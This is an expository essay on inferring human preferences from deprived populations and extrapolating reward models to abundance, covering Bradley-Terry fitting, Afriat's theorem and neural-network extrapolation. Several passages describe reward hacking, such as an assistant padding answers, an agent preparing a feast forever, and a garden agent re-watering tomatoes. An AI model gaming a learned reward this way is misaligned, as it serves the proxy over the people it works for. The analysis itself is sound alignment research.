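# Inferring human preferences from deprived populations and extrapolating them to abundance

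## Learning what people want from people who have little

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they choose, and many AI systems get their goals this way. Developers collect choices or ratings, fit a statistical model to them, and train the system to produce whatever the model scores highly. The result depends on the circumstances of the people choosing. If most of them had too little of some good, they will have chosen more of it nearly every time, so their choices give little or no information about when more stops helping or starts to hurt. Economists, nutritionists and psychologists face versions of the same problem when they have to predict how people with plenty will fare from observations of people with too little.

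The running example is an invented meal-planning assistant. Its developers recruit families who are short of food and can afford meat only once or twice a week. Each family chooses between two weekly menus that differ only in the number of servings of meat, and most choose the one with more. The developers then sell the assistant to households that could afford meat at every meal. To plan a week for one of these households, the assistant has to rank menus with eight, sixteen or thirty-two servings, but none of the families it learned from ever ate that much meat in a week.

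### How choices become scores

The part of the system that does the ranking is a reward model: a model that developers fit to human choices or ratings, and that gives each outcome a score which they then train the AI system to raise. The standard way to fit one to pairs of options is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, sets out as follows. Write r(A) for the score of menu A and r(B) for the score of menu B. The probability that a person picks A is then

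$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. To fit the model, a program calculates the probability that the current scores assign to each recorded choice, then adjusts the scores to raise these probabilities. This amounts to logistic regression on differences in score.

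A Bradley-Terry model learns only the differences between scores. Adding a hundred points to both menus' scores leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can fix the zero of the scale. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the zero by convention, requiring all the scores to sum to zero. The model could still learn where more becomes worse, because that depends only on differences. If people had compared eight servings with sixteen, for example, it could learn that sixteen scores below eight. But without a meaningful zero, the scale has no point that separates good weeks from bad ones.

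The formula also estimates how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it. Suppose one group of families is close to starving and another is only tired of lentils, and both pick the meatier menu nine times in ten. The fitted scores will be identical, though an extra serving does far more for the starving families. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that populations can produce the same pairwise data even when their preferences differ fundamentally in welfare terms.

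Sources differ on how much the field still relies on this recipe. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), it dominates current practice. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards reward models that write out a critique or check an answer against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, rubrics and automatically verifiable answers as sources of reward. The newer methods move the meal planner's difficulty but don't remove it. No program can verify how much meat is enough the way it can verify a sum, and a rubric can include a limit only if its writer already knows what the limit is. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, as Zhao derives, so it depends on the same families.

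### Three curves that start out together

The marginal utility of meat is the value that one more serving adds to a week's menu, which is the slope of the curve when the menu's value is plotted against servings of meat. Nobody can observe it directly. According to Ligon (2024), economists usually measure consumers' total spending and put this into a utility function whose shape they have assumed. A plateau is a range in which more of the good neither raises nor lowers value, so marginal utility is zero. A turning point is the amount beyond which more makes things worse, so marginal utility goes from positive to negative.

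The families in the example choose within the scarcity regime, where people have less of a good than they would take if it were free. The assistant's customers are in the satiated regime, where people already have as much as they want or can benefit from. The data cover only one or two servings a week in a household short of food. This range of amounts and circumstances is called the data's support, and a prediction outside it is an extrapolation.

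How little the support may settle is plain from three formulas. Let x be the number of servings divided by four, and let the value of the menu be one of these:

- 10 ln(1 + x), which rises for ever;
- 10 (1 − e^(−x)), which levels off just under 10;
- 10 x e^(−x/2), which climbs to a peak at eight servings and then falls.

For small x, all three curves are close to 10 (x − x²/2). They start with the same slope, which begins to shrink at the same rate, so even a careful measurement of diminishing returns among the poorest families would not distinguish them.

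| Servings a week | Rises for ever | Levels off | Turns down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that families choosing between one serving and two would pick two 86 per cent of the time on the rising curve, 85 per cent on the one that levels off and 84 per cent on the one that turns down. With 400 such comparisons, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, as wide as the whole spread. Surveying more families would not help much, because multiplying the rising curve by 9.3 instead of 10 makes it predict the same share as the falling one for this pair of menus. But if families choose between eight servings and sixteen, the predicted share who take sixteen is 99 per cent on the rising curve, 76 per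 cent on the one that levels off and 13 per cent on the one that turns down.

Of the three shapes, the one that turns down is arguably the normal case for a single good. Coombs and Avrunin (1977), in *Single-peaked functions and the theory of preference*, noted that preference, pleasure and interest often rise to a peak and then fall, and tried to derive this pattern from how people process an option's good and bad attributes. They found that a single peak is inevitable with one underlying component and quite likely with two, but has to be contrived with three or more. Meat has at least two components, the nourishment and the harm done by excess, and the peak lies where one more serving adds as much harm as good. Families who eat two servings a week may never experience the harm. Their choices then reflect only the benefit, so nothing in those choices would make a curve based on them turn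 down.

Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay mainly about moral rules, uses a rail analogy that also fits this problem. Several lines of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network share one track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, and a passenger who rides only that stretch doesn't need to know which line the train is on. After West Oakland, one line goes on to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

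Training makes the divergence between the curves matter more, because it pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, and on a rising curve the highest scores are furthest from the data. Zhao treats this as a form of covariate shift, in which a model is applied to inputs unlike those it was fitted to, and gives an example from ordinary chatbots. Suppose raters are, in effect, short of detail, and prefer detailed answers because the terse ones left out important qualifications. The reward model may learn to reward length, and the trained system may then pad its answers until they are less useful.

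Developers usually penalise the assistant for straying from the model it started as, which is a partial defence. Zhao proves that the ideal result gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. On the rising curve, thirty-two servings outscore eight by 11 points, so the odds of the larger menu against the smaller go up ninefold when β is 5 and about 59,000-fold when β is 1. A language model trained on a great deal of text about diet will rarely propose thirty-two servings to begin with, so a moderate penalty may be enough for meat. The penalty protects least when the starting model has no sensible default, as with a good that hardly anyone has yet had in plenty.

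### Choosing, feeling and benefiting

The "value" that the curve measures could be what people choose, how they feel, or what is good for them, and each can peak at a different amount. If meat were free, a family might serve it fourteen times a week, get no added enjoyment after the seventh serving, and be healthiest with four. A reward model fitted to that family's choices would put the turning point at fourteen, even with data on every amount and no sampling error.

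Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. Even a considered judgement in favour of something does not make it beneficial, since parents can sincerely believe that daily meat is good for their children and be wrong. Behavioural welfare economics separates the values people act on from their welfare. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) uses a different function for each, and allows for states in which a person's own decision rule lowers their welfare. An analyst may, for instance, treat long-run utility as the true standard and short-run cravings as mistakes, but that is an ethical decision, which data on people's choices cannot settle.

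Deprivation makes it hard to separate what people choose, what they enjoy and what benefits them. A family that gets one serving a week would choose a second, enjoy it and benefit from it, so data from such families cannot show which of the three a model has learned. The same Slate Star Codex essay describes a parallel in happiness research. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, but the ranking of countries depends on the measure. Scandinavia ranks highest when people rate their lives from worst to best, Latin America when they report positive emotion, and Africa when they say how meaningful their lives are.

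Most alignment research treats people's choices as their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant. If a paper does not say who the people were, readers can hardly find out what they lacked. The review also found that 53 per cent of the papers treated values as static, but this figure is less reliable because its annotators agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent on the question about preferences.

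### Missing amounts and changing wants

The meal planner can go wrong in two separate ways when it moves from poor families to rich ones. First, nobody in the data had eight servings, so the score for eight is a guess. Second, wants change with the state of the person choosing. A hungry person and a full one may value the same plate differently, in which case the scores are wrong for the new customers even at one or two servings, where there is plenty of data. If value is v(x, s), where x is the amount and s is the chooser's state, the developers have observed only low x with s fixed at "short of food".

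Hunger is the clearest example of such a state. Nettle (2017), in *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?*, cites a meta-analysis in which hungry participants became more willing to work or pay for food, less willing to work or pay for any other reward, and more impatient. A reward model trained on their choices would overrate food relative to everything else a household might want. Nettle also reviews evidence that poor people in affluent societies are often hungry even though their average calorie intake is adequate or more than adequate. Two groups can therefore have the same average intake but differ in how hungry they are when they make choices, and a check on amounts alone would miss this difference. Nettle presents the paper's broader claim, that hunger explains part of the behavioural gap between rich and poor, as a hypothesis to test. The evidence that hunger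 affects what people will pay for food is stronger.

Circumstances can shape people's food choices just as hunger can. *From intention–behavior gap to dietary affordances*, a theoretical account of eating habits, argues that food insecurity changes the decision itself, because when money is short, a failed recipe or a meal the children refuse can mean wasted money and nothing else to eat. A family in that position sensibly sticks to dishes it knows. The meal planner would record this as a dislike of variety and keep planning the same four dinners for people who could afford to waste one.

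Some of the errors are underestimates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that preferences adapt to what is available. People who have gone without something for long enough may stop asking for it, and a model fitted to their choices would then undervalue it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can reasonably treat wants as fixed if it deals with people over short periods and apart from their wider social setting. An assistant meant to serve people as they move out of poverty does not meet that condition.

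The remedies differ as well. Showing the hungry families menus with eight and sixteen servings would fill in the missing amounts, but the answers would still come from hungry people, who have to imagine being full. People tend to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, which is known as projection bias. Asking well-fed customers about menus with one or two servings would correct for hunger but provide no data on large amounts. Even choices among small amounts reflect a tight budget, since a family may buy lentils only because it can't afford beef.

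The natural measure of the misjudgement is the value lost, meaning the difference between the best possible outcome and the one the system brings about. This loss depends on the true curve as much as on the model's mistake. If the meal planner follows the rising curve, it recommends thirty-two servings. If the true curve levels off, the household only wastes money. But if the true curve turns down, the household ends up at 1.5 points when 7.4 were possible, which is worse than a family with a single serving. To detect the error before the household eats that much, either somebody must observe people who have more than the families in the data, or the model must include a term for harm whose size comes from another source.

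## What choices made on a tight budget can reveal

The meal planner's developers asked families to compare menus, but economists more often have to work from shopping records. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem shows how much those records can establish about a shopper's values, and why more records of the same kind may never reveal a turning point.

### Afriat's theorem

The data are a list of shopping trips. Each entry gives the prices and the bundle, meaning the quantity of each good the shopper bought. If a shopper bought bundle A when bundle B cost no more, they like A at least as much as B. If B cost less, they like A better, because they could have bought B and a little extra.

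Suppose meat costs 4 a serving and lentils cost 1 a portion, and a family spends 9 on two servings of meat and one portion of lentils. It could have bought one serving and four portions for 8, so it prefers what it bought. In another week, meat costs 1 and lentils cost 2, and the family spends 9 on one serving and four portions, although two servings and one portion would have cost 4. The family has now preferred each bundle to the other, which no stable set of values can explain. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such cycles, however long. If a family's purchases show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one bundle is at least as good as another, GARP requires that the family never buy the second when the first would cost less.

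*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), gives the theorem as four equivalent statements about a finite list of purchases. The bundle bought on trip t is x_t, and the prices are p_t.

1. Some locally non-satiated preference explains every purchase. (Locally non-satiated means that for any bundle, a change as small as you like could improve it.)
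2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of trips s and t, u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

The step from the second statement to the third is the hard one. Here u_t is a score for the bundle on trip t, and λ_t is the value of an extra unit of money on that trip. Dziewulski and colleagues begin with the purchases that no other purchase beats and work down the ranking, setting each u low enough and each λ high enough to satisfy the inequalities. The utility function then follows from a formula:

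$$U(x) = \min_t \{u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)\}$$

A small case shows what this formula does outside the data. Lentils cost 1 a portion in both of two weeks. Meat costs 4 in the first week, when the family buys one serving and four portions, and 2 in the second, when it buys three servings and two portions. It spends 8 each time. There is no cycle, since the second bundle would have cost 14 in the first week. Scores of 0 and 4, with both λs equal to 1, satisfy the inequalities, and for m servings and l portions the formula becomes

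$$U = \min(4m + l - 8,\; 2m + l - 4)$$

Each serving beyond the second adds 2 points, without limit. Thirty-two servings with two portions of lentils score 62, though the family could never have bought more than four servings. Any function that matches this one up to four servings and then levels off or falls explains the purchases equally well.

### What shopping records cannot expose

The first of the four statements requires only that some small change would always please the family. The last is much stronger because it requires monotonicity, meaning that more of every good is always better. Yet any finite list of purchases that fits the first statement also fits the last. The economist Hal Varian concluded in 1982 that finitely many purchases from ordinary budgets cannot reveal a failure of continuity, concavity or monotonicity.

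Inverse reinforcement learning recovers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses Afriat's theorem to do this for radars that adapt to their targets. Because many utility functions fit the same data, Krishnamurthy recommends estimating a whole set of them. But every function that Afriat's formula generates keeps rising as quantities increase. A developer who took that set as the family's possible values would therefore be assuming that more is always better for the family, without evidence from its choices.

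Longer records don't solve this. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Philip Reny showed in 2015 that even an infinite list of purchases fits some increasing utility function if it contains no cycles, though the function may not be continuous or concave. The absence of cycles also doesn't prove that the family has stable values. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli point out that a test on finitely many choices cannot distinguish a person who truly fits a model from one who only passes the test.

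Local non-satiation is a weaker assumption than it sounds. It requires only that some small change to any bundle would improve it. Economists need some such condition because a person who was indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything. A person who has had too much meat still satisfies it, because a little less meat would be an improvement, and so does a person who has had exactly enough meat but would like more lentils.

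The assumption implies that shoppers spend everything they have. If a shopper kept some money back, she could have afforded every bundle close to the one she chose, and she would have preferred one of them. Unspent money with no other use would therefore be evidence that she had enough of everything on sale. Shopping records seldom include unspent money. Analysts usually treat a shopper's spending as her income, which Echenique (2019) concedes in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* is sometimes questionable. Even recorded savings wouldn't prove satiation, because the shopper can spend them later.

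### Two people with the same receipts

Imagine two shoppers, Ada and Ben. Ada wants no more than five servings of meat a week, while Ben wants more however much he has. The example needs a second good because a shopper who could buy only meat would spend the whole budget on it under any increasing utility function.

Ada and Ben both value a portion of lentils at 2 points. For Ada, m servings of meat are worth 10m − m² points, which peaks at 25 with five servings. Ben values the first three servings as she does, at 21 points in total, but each serving after that adds 4 points for him. Each has 9 to spend in a week, and lentils cost 1 a portion.

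| Choice on offer | Servings Ada takes | Servings Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| Meat at 4 a serving | 1 | 1 |
| Meat at 3 a serving | 2 | 2 |
| Meat at 1 a serving | 4 | 9 |
| Up to twelve free servings | 5 | 12 |
| A package of four or of eight, with no leftovers allowed | 4 | 8 |

When meat costs 3, each of them can afford at most three servings, and each buys two. Raising the price further wouldn't reveal any difference between their preferences, because they differ only over amounts they can't afford.

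A price of 1 does separate them, but it still doesn't show that Ada has a limit. She stops at four because a fifth serving would add 1 point and replace a portion of lentils worth 2. By Afriat's theorem, her receipts are also consistent with always wanting more meat, and would be even if she had 900 to spend. As long as meat costs something and the money has another use, people stop buying before the next serving becomes worthless, so even rich people's receipts never show the falling part of the curve.

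Afriat's theorem assumes that every good has a positive price, so it does not cover free meat. When Ada is offered twelve free servings, she takes five. Her scarcity regime ends there, but this choice does not show whether a sixth serving would harm her or make no difference. Her choice about the package with no leftovers shows that too many servings do harm her, because she prefers four servings, worth 24 points, to eight, worth 16. If her curve had levelled off at 25 instead, she would have taken the eight.

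If a family compares two menus by imagining eating everything on them, each menu is also a forced bundle. The limit from Afriat's theorem therefore does not apply to a reward model fitted to such comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. It does apply when developers learn from purchases, or when they offer only menus that the families could have afforded.

### What non-linear prices add

A buffet with a flat entry fee works like free provision, since each further plate costs nothing. But if every extra serving costs something, varying the price with the quantity doesn't help find a turning point. Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli showed in 2009 that purchases without cycles still fit a strictly increasing utility function under any continuous price schedule where buying more always costs more.

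Such schedules can test whether preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. If preferences are convex, a bundle's score cannot fall and then recover as one good increases and the others stay fixed. For example, if sixteen servings score lower than eight, no larger number of servings can score higher than sixteen servings do. A developer who could rely on convexity would therefore need only one comparison that the larger menu lost to conclude that adding still more of that good would not raise the score.

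Choices made at fixed prices cannot test whether preferences are convex. A half-and-half mixture of two bundles costs the average of the two, so if the mixture is cheaper than the bundle a family bought, the other bundle is cheaper still. A family that turned down a cheaper mixture both times would therefore have bought each bundle when the other was cheaper, which is a cycle. Prices that rise with quantity can provide a test. For example, the first five servings of meat might cost 1 each and any more 20 each, while lentils cost 2 a portion. A family spends 15 on one serving of meat and seven portions of lentils. The next week the prices of meat and lentils are swapped, and the family spends 15 on seven servings of meat and one portion of lentils. Four of each would have cost 12 in either week, so the family prefers both its purchases to the mixture, which no convex and increasing preference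 allows. There is no cycle, because each week's purchase would have cost 47 in the other week.

Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, turn this reasoning into a general test. Under a convex preference, every mixture of a set of purchases is at least as good as the worst purchase in the set. The set must therefore contain at least one purchase that the consumer has not shown a strict preference for over any of the mixtures, or over anything that ranks at least as high as a mixture. Quah and Tang prove that a finite set of purchases from budgets of any shape fits a convex and strictly increasing preference exactly when every subset meets this condition. Their algorithm needs no more checks than there are purchases. They also show that if the unaffordable bundles form a convex set, as they do under bulk discounts, any purchases that reveal no preference cycles fit a convex preference,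 so the test cannot detect a non-convex one.

Real choices are sometimes inconsistent with convex preferences. In an experiment reported in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2022), 65 American undergraduates chose from 20 menus, each with ten contracts to copy between one and ten tables from a Peruvian census of 1876. Pay rose from 3 dollars for one table to about 27 for ten, but not in a straight line, and one choice counted for real. By a standard that random choices would seldom meet, 77 per cent of the students made choices consistent with some non-satiated utility function. Of those, 82 per cent were also consistent with convex preferences. The other 18 per cent are too many for a developer to assume that everyone's preferences are convex, although students trading leisure for money may be a poor guide to how people value food. Eleven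 students chose the same number of tables every time, which is consistent with almost any theory.

### Wanting something as a means

Ada and Ben want meat for its own sake, but people also choose things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

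Marklund and colleagues model the world as a set of states, each of which pays a reward, r, whenever the agent is in it. The human wants the highest average reward per step. Each state also has a value, V, which is the total reward above or below that average that the best policy can expect from there on. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V$$

for some positive c and some k, which only change the scale and its zero. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

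Their example has three states, which could be an ordinary day, a day of preparing a feast, and the feast itself. The reward is 0 on an ordinary day, −1 on a day of preparation, and a large amount, M, on the day of the feast. On an ordinary day the agent can do nothing or try to start preparing, which succeeds with a small probability, ε. Once it is preparing, it can hold the feast the next day or keep preparing. After a feast, it returns to an ordinary day. The best policy always tries to start preparing, then holds the feast the next day. The worst policy also tries to start preparing, but then prepares forever, for an average reward of −1 a day.

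Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. A full round then takes 102 days on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 a day. A day of preparation has a reward of −1, but its value is only about 2 points below the feast's because the feast comes next. If β is 0.03 and the scale puts ordinary days at 0, the learned reward is 1.94 for each day of preparation but averages only 1.00 a day over a full round. An agent trained on this reward will prepare for ever and never hold the feast. In this case, the same happens for any β above about 0.02.

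Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this result within the three-state example. If the degree of conflation is at least β\* for every M and ε, then for large enough M and small enough ε, any policy that maximises the learned reward earns an average of −1, the worst possible. The proof works whenever ε is below β\*/3 and M is above 9/β\*². If β\* is 0.1, for example, ε must be below 1/30 and M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and maximising the learned reward also fails in the feast example under milder ones.

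Theorem 2 shows how ordinary training can produce the confusion. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may consider where each clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people's choices depend on the rewards within a clip plus the value of its last state. The usual fitting method attributes the choices to the rewards alone. The learned reward equals V plus a constant (so β is 1) if each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited. With longer clips, the method learns some blend of reward and value.

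Theorem 3 applies that result to the three-state example. For every ε between 0 and 1, an agent trained on such comparisons ends up with the worst average if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is only 1.01 when ε is 1/100 and 2.33 when ε is 1/2. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, since the theorem already assumes an infinite number.

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers only their example, and they leave a general version to future work. They think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward will rarely be an exact blend of reward and value. They expect the problem to arise when the agent can reach the best states only rarely but can often return to states that lead towards them and give well below average reward. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. They cite work by Bradley Knox and colleagues on rewards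 that measure how far each action falls short of the best one available. Using an exact measure as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, although agents trained on approximate versions did poorly.

Scarcity may make more of people's wants instrumental, though this is an inference, because the paper does not discuss poverty. A family short of food may buy meat so that the children grow, and fill the larder in case next month is lean. Once the family's income is secure, a full larder serves little purpose, but a reward model fitted to its choices from the lean years would still reward an assistant for filling it. The inference is plausible but could be wrong, because relief from hunger is an end in itself, and rich households also want many things, such as qualifications, mainly for what they bring.

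*Repairing Reward Functions* offers a small example of a reward that outlasts the need, from a simulated garden where an agent waters tomatoes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a standard learner that had gathered 1,800 comparisons between paths. In many of them, one path crossed more tomato squares than the other, and the path with more was always preferred. The learner came to reward every entry to a tomato square, although the true reward came only from the first visit, which watered the plant. The paper calls this mistaking a means for an end. It is also a mistake about satiation, since a watered tomato needs no more water.

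Instrumental wants also complicate the free offer that distinguished Ada from Ben. If Ada were behind with the rent, she might take all twelve servings, eat five and sell the rest, and her choice would look the same as Ben's. If she can sell, store or give away the leftovers, the offer doesn't measure how much meat she wants to eat.

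## What a fitted reward model predicts beyond its data

Ada wants at most five servings of meat a week, and Ben always wants more, but they put the same values on the first three servings. A reward model fitted to either person's values over that range will still score ten servings. That score reflects the kind of model the developers chose, because neither person has given any evidence about how they value ten servings.

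### Three models of Ada's curve

Ada's values still follow u(x) = 10x − x², so three servings are worth 21 points, five are worth 25 and ten are worth 0. Suppose the developers know her exact value for every amount from 0 to 3, meat is free, and their assistant can supply at most ten servings. They might fit one of three models:

- A straight line. With the data spread evenly from 0 to 3, the least-squares line is 7x + 1.5. It is never more than 1.5 points out within the data, and it accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variation in Ada's values. At ten servings it predicts 71.5.
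- A curve that follows u up to three servings and then keeps the slope it had there. The slope of u is 10 − 2x, which is 4 at three servings, so the prediction at ten is 21 + 4 × 7 = 49.
- A logarithmic curve, b ln(1 + x), that passes through the true values at 0 and 3. This makes b about 15.1, and the prediction at ten is 36.3.

All three scores are still rising at ten servings, so an assistant that maximises any of them will supply ten, and Ada will get 0 points when she could have had 25. The logarithmic curve leads to the same choice even though it predicts only about half as much as the line. The second model happens to be exactly right for Ben, for whom ten servings are worth 49.

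A quadratic fitted to the same data would correctly put Ada's peak at five. It would put Ben's there too, since his data are identical, and he has no peak. (With noisy data, the estimated peak would also be imprecise.)

Weaker assumptions allow a wide range of answers. If the developers assume only that each extra serving adds no more than the one before, the curve cannot rise above its tangent at three servings. Ten servings are then worth at most 49, which rules out the straight line's prediction but sets no lower limit. The developers could instead assume a maximum slope. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) proves that some neural network can match any given function with a maximum slope, with an error of at most that slope times the distance from the data, plus a small term. Ada's slope is never steeper than 10 between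 0 and 10 servings, and ten servings lie 7 beyond the data, so her value at ten could be up to 70 points above or below her value at three, anywhere from −49 to 91.

Charging for meat helps, but a small charge is not enough. If each serving costs the equivalent of 1 point, Ada's best amount is 4.5, where the slope of u equals the cost. All three models still favour ten. Since her net value falls with the square of the distance from the best amount, the mistake now costs her 5.5², or 30.25 points. Higher costs separate the models:

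| Cost per serving | Best for Ada | Straight line | Slope at the edge | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Once a serving costs 4 or more, Ada's best amount lies within the data, so a model that fits well there will get it about right. The straight line still puts the best amount at ten until the cost reaches 7. Outside the data, the errors are largest when the good is cheap, as it usually is for people who have plenty of it.

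### Learning curvature from comparisons

The developers in this example knew Ada's values, but reward models are usually fitted to comparisons. If Ada never makes a mistake, she picks the larger of any two amounts between 0 and 3. Every increasing function fits those answers, including x² and eˣ, under which each serving is worth more than the last.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what one can infer about a reward from unlimited data of various kinds. From comparisons without noise, one can infer only the order of the options, but if the comparisons have the noise that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, one can also infer how much the options' rewards differ.

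Knowing only the order of people's preferences is a limitation even within the data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm that learns only which of two answers people prefer can always select the best available model, because it cannot weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. Similarly, a meal planner with a limited stock of meat that knew only the order of each household's preferences could not tell whether a third serving for one household was worth more than a first serving for another.

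Choices between combinations of weekly servings can reveal some curvature even when the choices contain no noise. If values add up across weeks, Ada prefers 1.5 servings in each of two weeks, worth 25.5 points in total, to three servings in one week and none in the other, worth 21. If value rose in a straight line with servings, the two options would be worth the same. But if the menus differ only in one week's meat, the only evidence of curvature is how often people choose each menu.

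Suppose each point of difference in value adds 0.1 to the log-odds of Ada's choice. Her log-odds of taking one serving over none, two over one and three over two are then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so she takes the larger amount 71, 67 and 62 per cent of the time. If the log-odds kept falling by 0.2, they would be 0.1 for the fifth serving and −0.1 for the sixth, which puts the peak at five. That is an extrapolation, because her choices don't show that the decline stays even. The logarithmic curve predicts shares of 74, 65 and 61 per cent, and it would take many comparisons to distinguish these from Ada's. More consistent choices would make the two curves harder to tell apart. If each point added 1 to the log-odds, all three shares would exceed 99 per cent, and the developers would have to estimate the curvature from the few times she took the smaller amount.

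Reading curvature from frequencies also assumes that people attend equally well to every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and writes the log-odds for a pair as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value on full reflection, β is how much attention the person gives to that pair, and η is any default leaning, such as a habit of picking the first option. Choice frequencies alone cannot separate the three. With no default leaning, any set of values that ranks each pair the right way fits the data perfectly if β can vary between pairs. Ada's choices fit a straight line worth 7 points a serving if her attention is 0.129 for the first serving, 0.1 for the second and 0.071 for the third. That is a believable story about someone who cares less about food comparisons once she has eaten, and more comparisons of the same kind would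 not rule it out.

Uneven attention can even create a turning point within the range of the data. In one of Xing's examples, put in terms of meat, people truly value three servings above two and two above one. They pick three over two 60 per cent of the time, three over one 60 per cent, and two over one 88 per cent. Most choices in each pair match the true preference, but the Bradley-Terry model scores two servings above three because two beats one far more often than three does.

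A real turning point can disappear from the fitted model in a similar way. If the harm from eating too much meat takes years to appear, people comparing eight servings with sixteen may split almost evenly because they cannot see it, and the model would then show a plateau. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and found more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) than sampling noise would produce. No single set of scores can represent such preferences.

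### Neural networks outside their data

A neural network can fit curves of almost any shape within its data, so its developers don't choose a formula as they did for Ada. But its structure and training still influence what it predicts beyond the data. The simplest case is a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so the function eventually becomes linear in every direction.

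*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the slope of a two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error approaches a constant along any straight path away from the origin. The difference between the slope and this constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. The constant depends on the training data and the direction, and need not equal the slope at the edge of the data. The result assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps.

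Xu and colleagues then tested ordinary networks, with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they followed 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the data and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each. More than 96 per cent of the lines had an R² above 0.99, so the predictions usually became linear almost immediately outside the data. The networks failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

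Neural networks can extrapolate badly even when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a network recovers a linear function if its training data cover every direction from the origin, and found much larger errors when some inputs were always positive. Numbers of servings are never negative, so training data made up of raw counts don't cover every direction.

A network extrapolates better when its inputs already include the nonlinear relationship it would otherwise have to learn. Xu and colleagues tested this on the motion of bodies under gravity. They rewrote the inputs using the formula for gravitational pull, which left the network with an almost linear task, and its predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. The equivalent for Ada would be an input that already measured excess, and someone would have to know what counts as excess to build it.

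Many language models use other units, such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that Xu's theorem does not cover. A single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones, but a network of them can keep a steady slope on both sides. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a network of 64 GELU units. The 34 units with positive input weights dominated on the right, and the 30 with negative input weights dominated on the left. Far from the data, the slope settled at +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the true slopes of ±6 at the edges of the fitted range. At x = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

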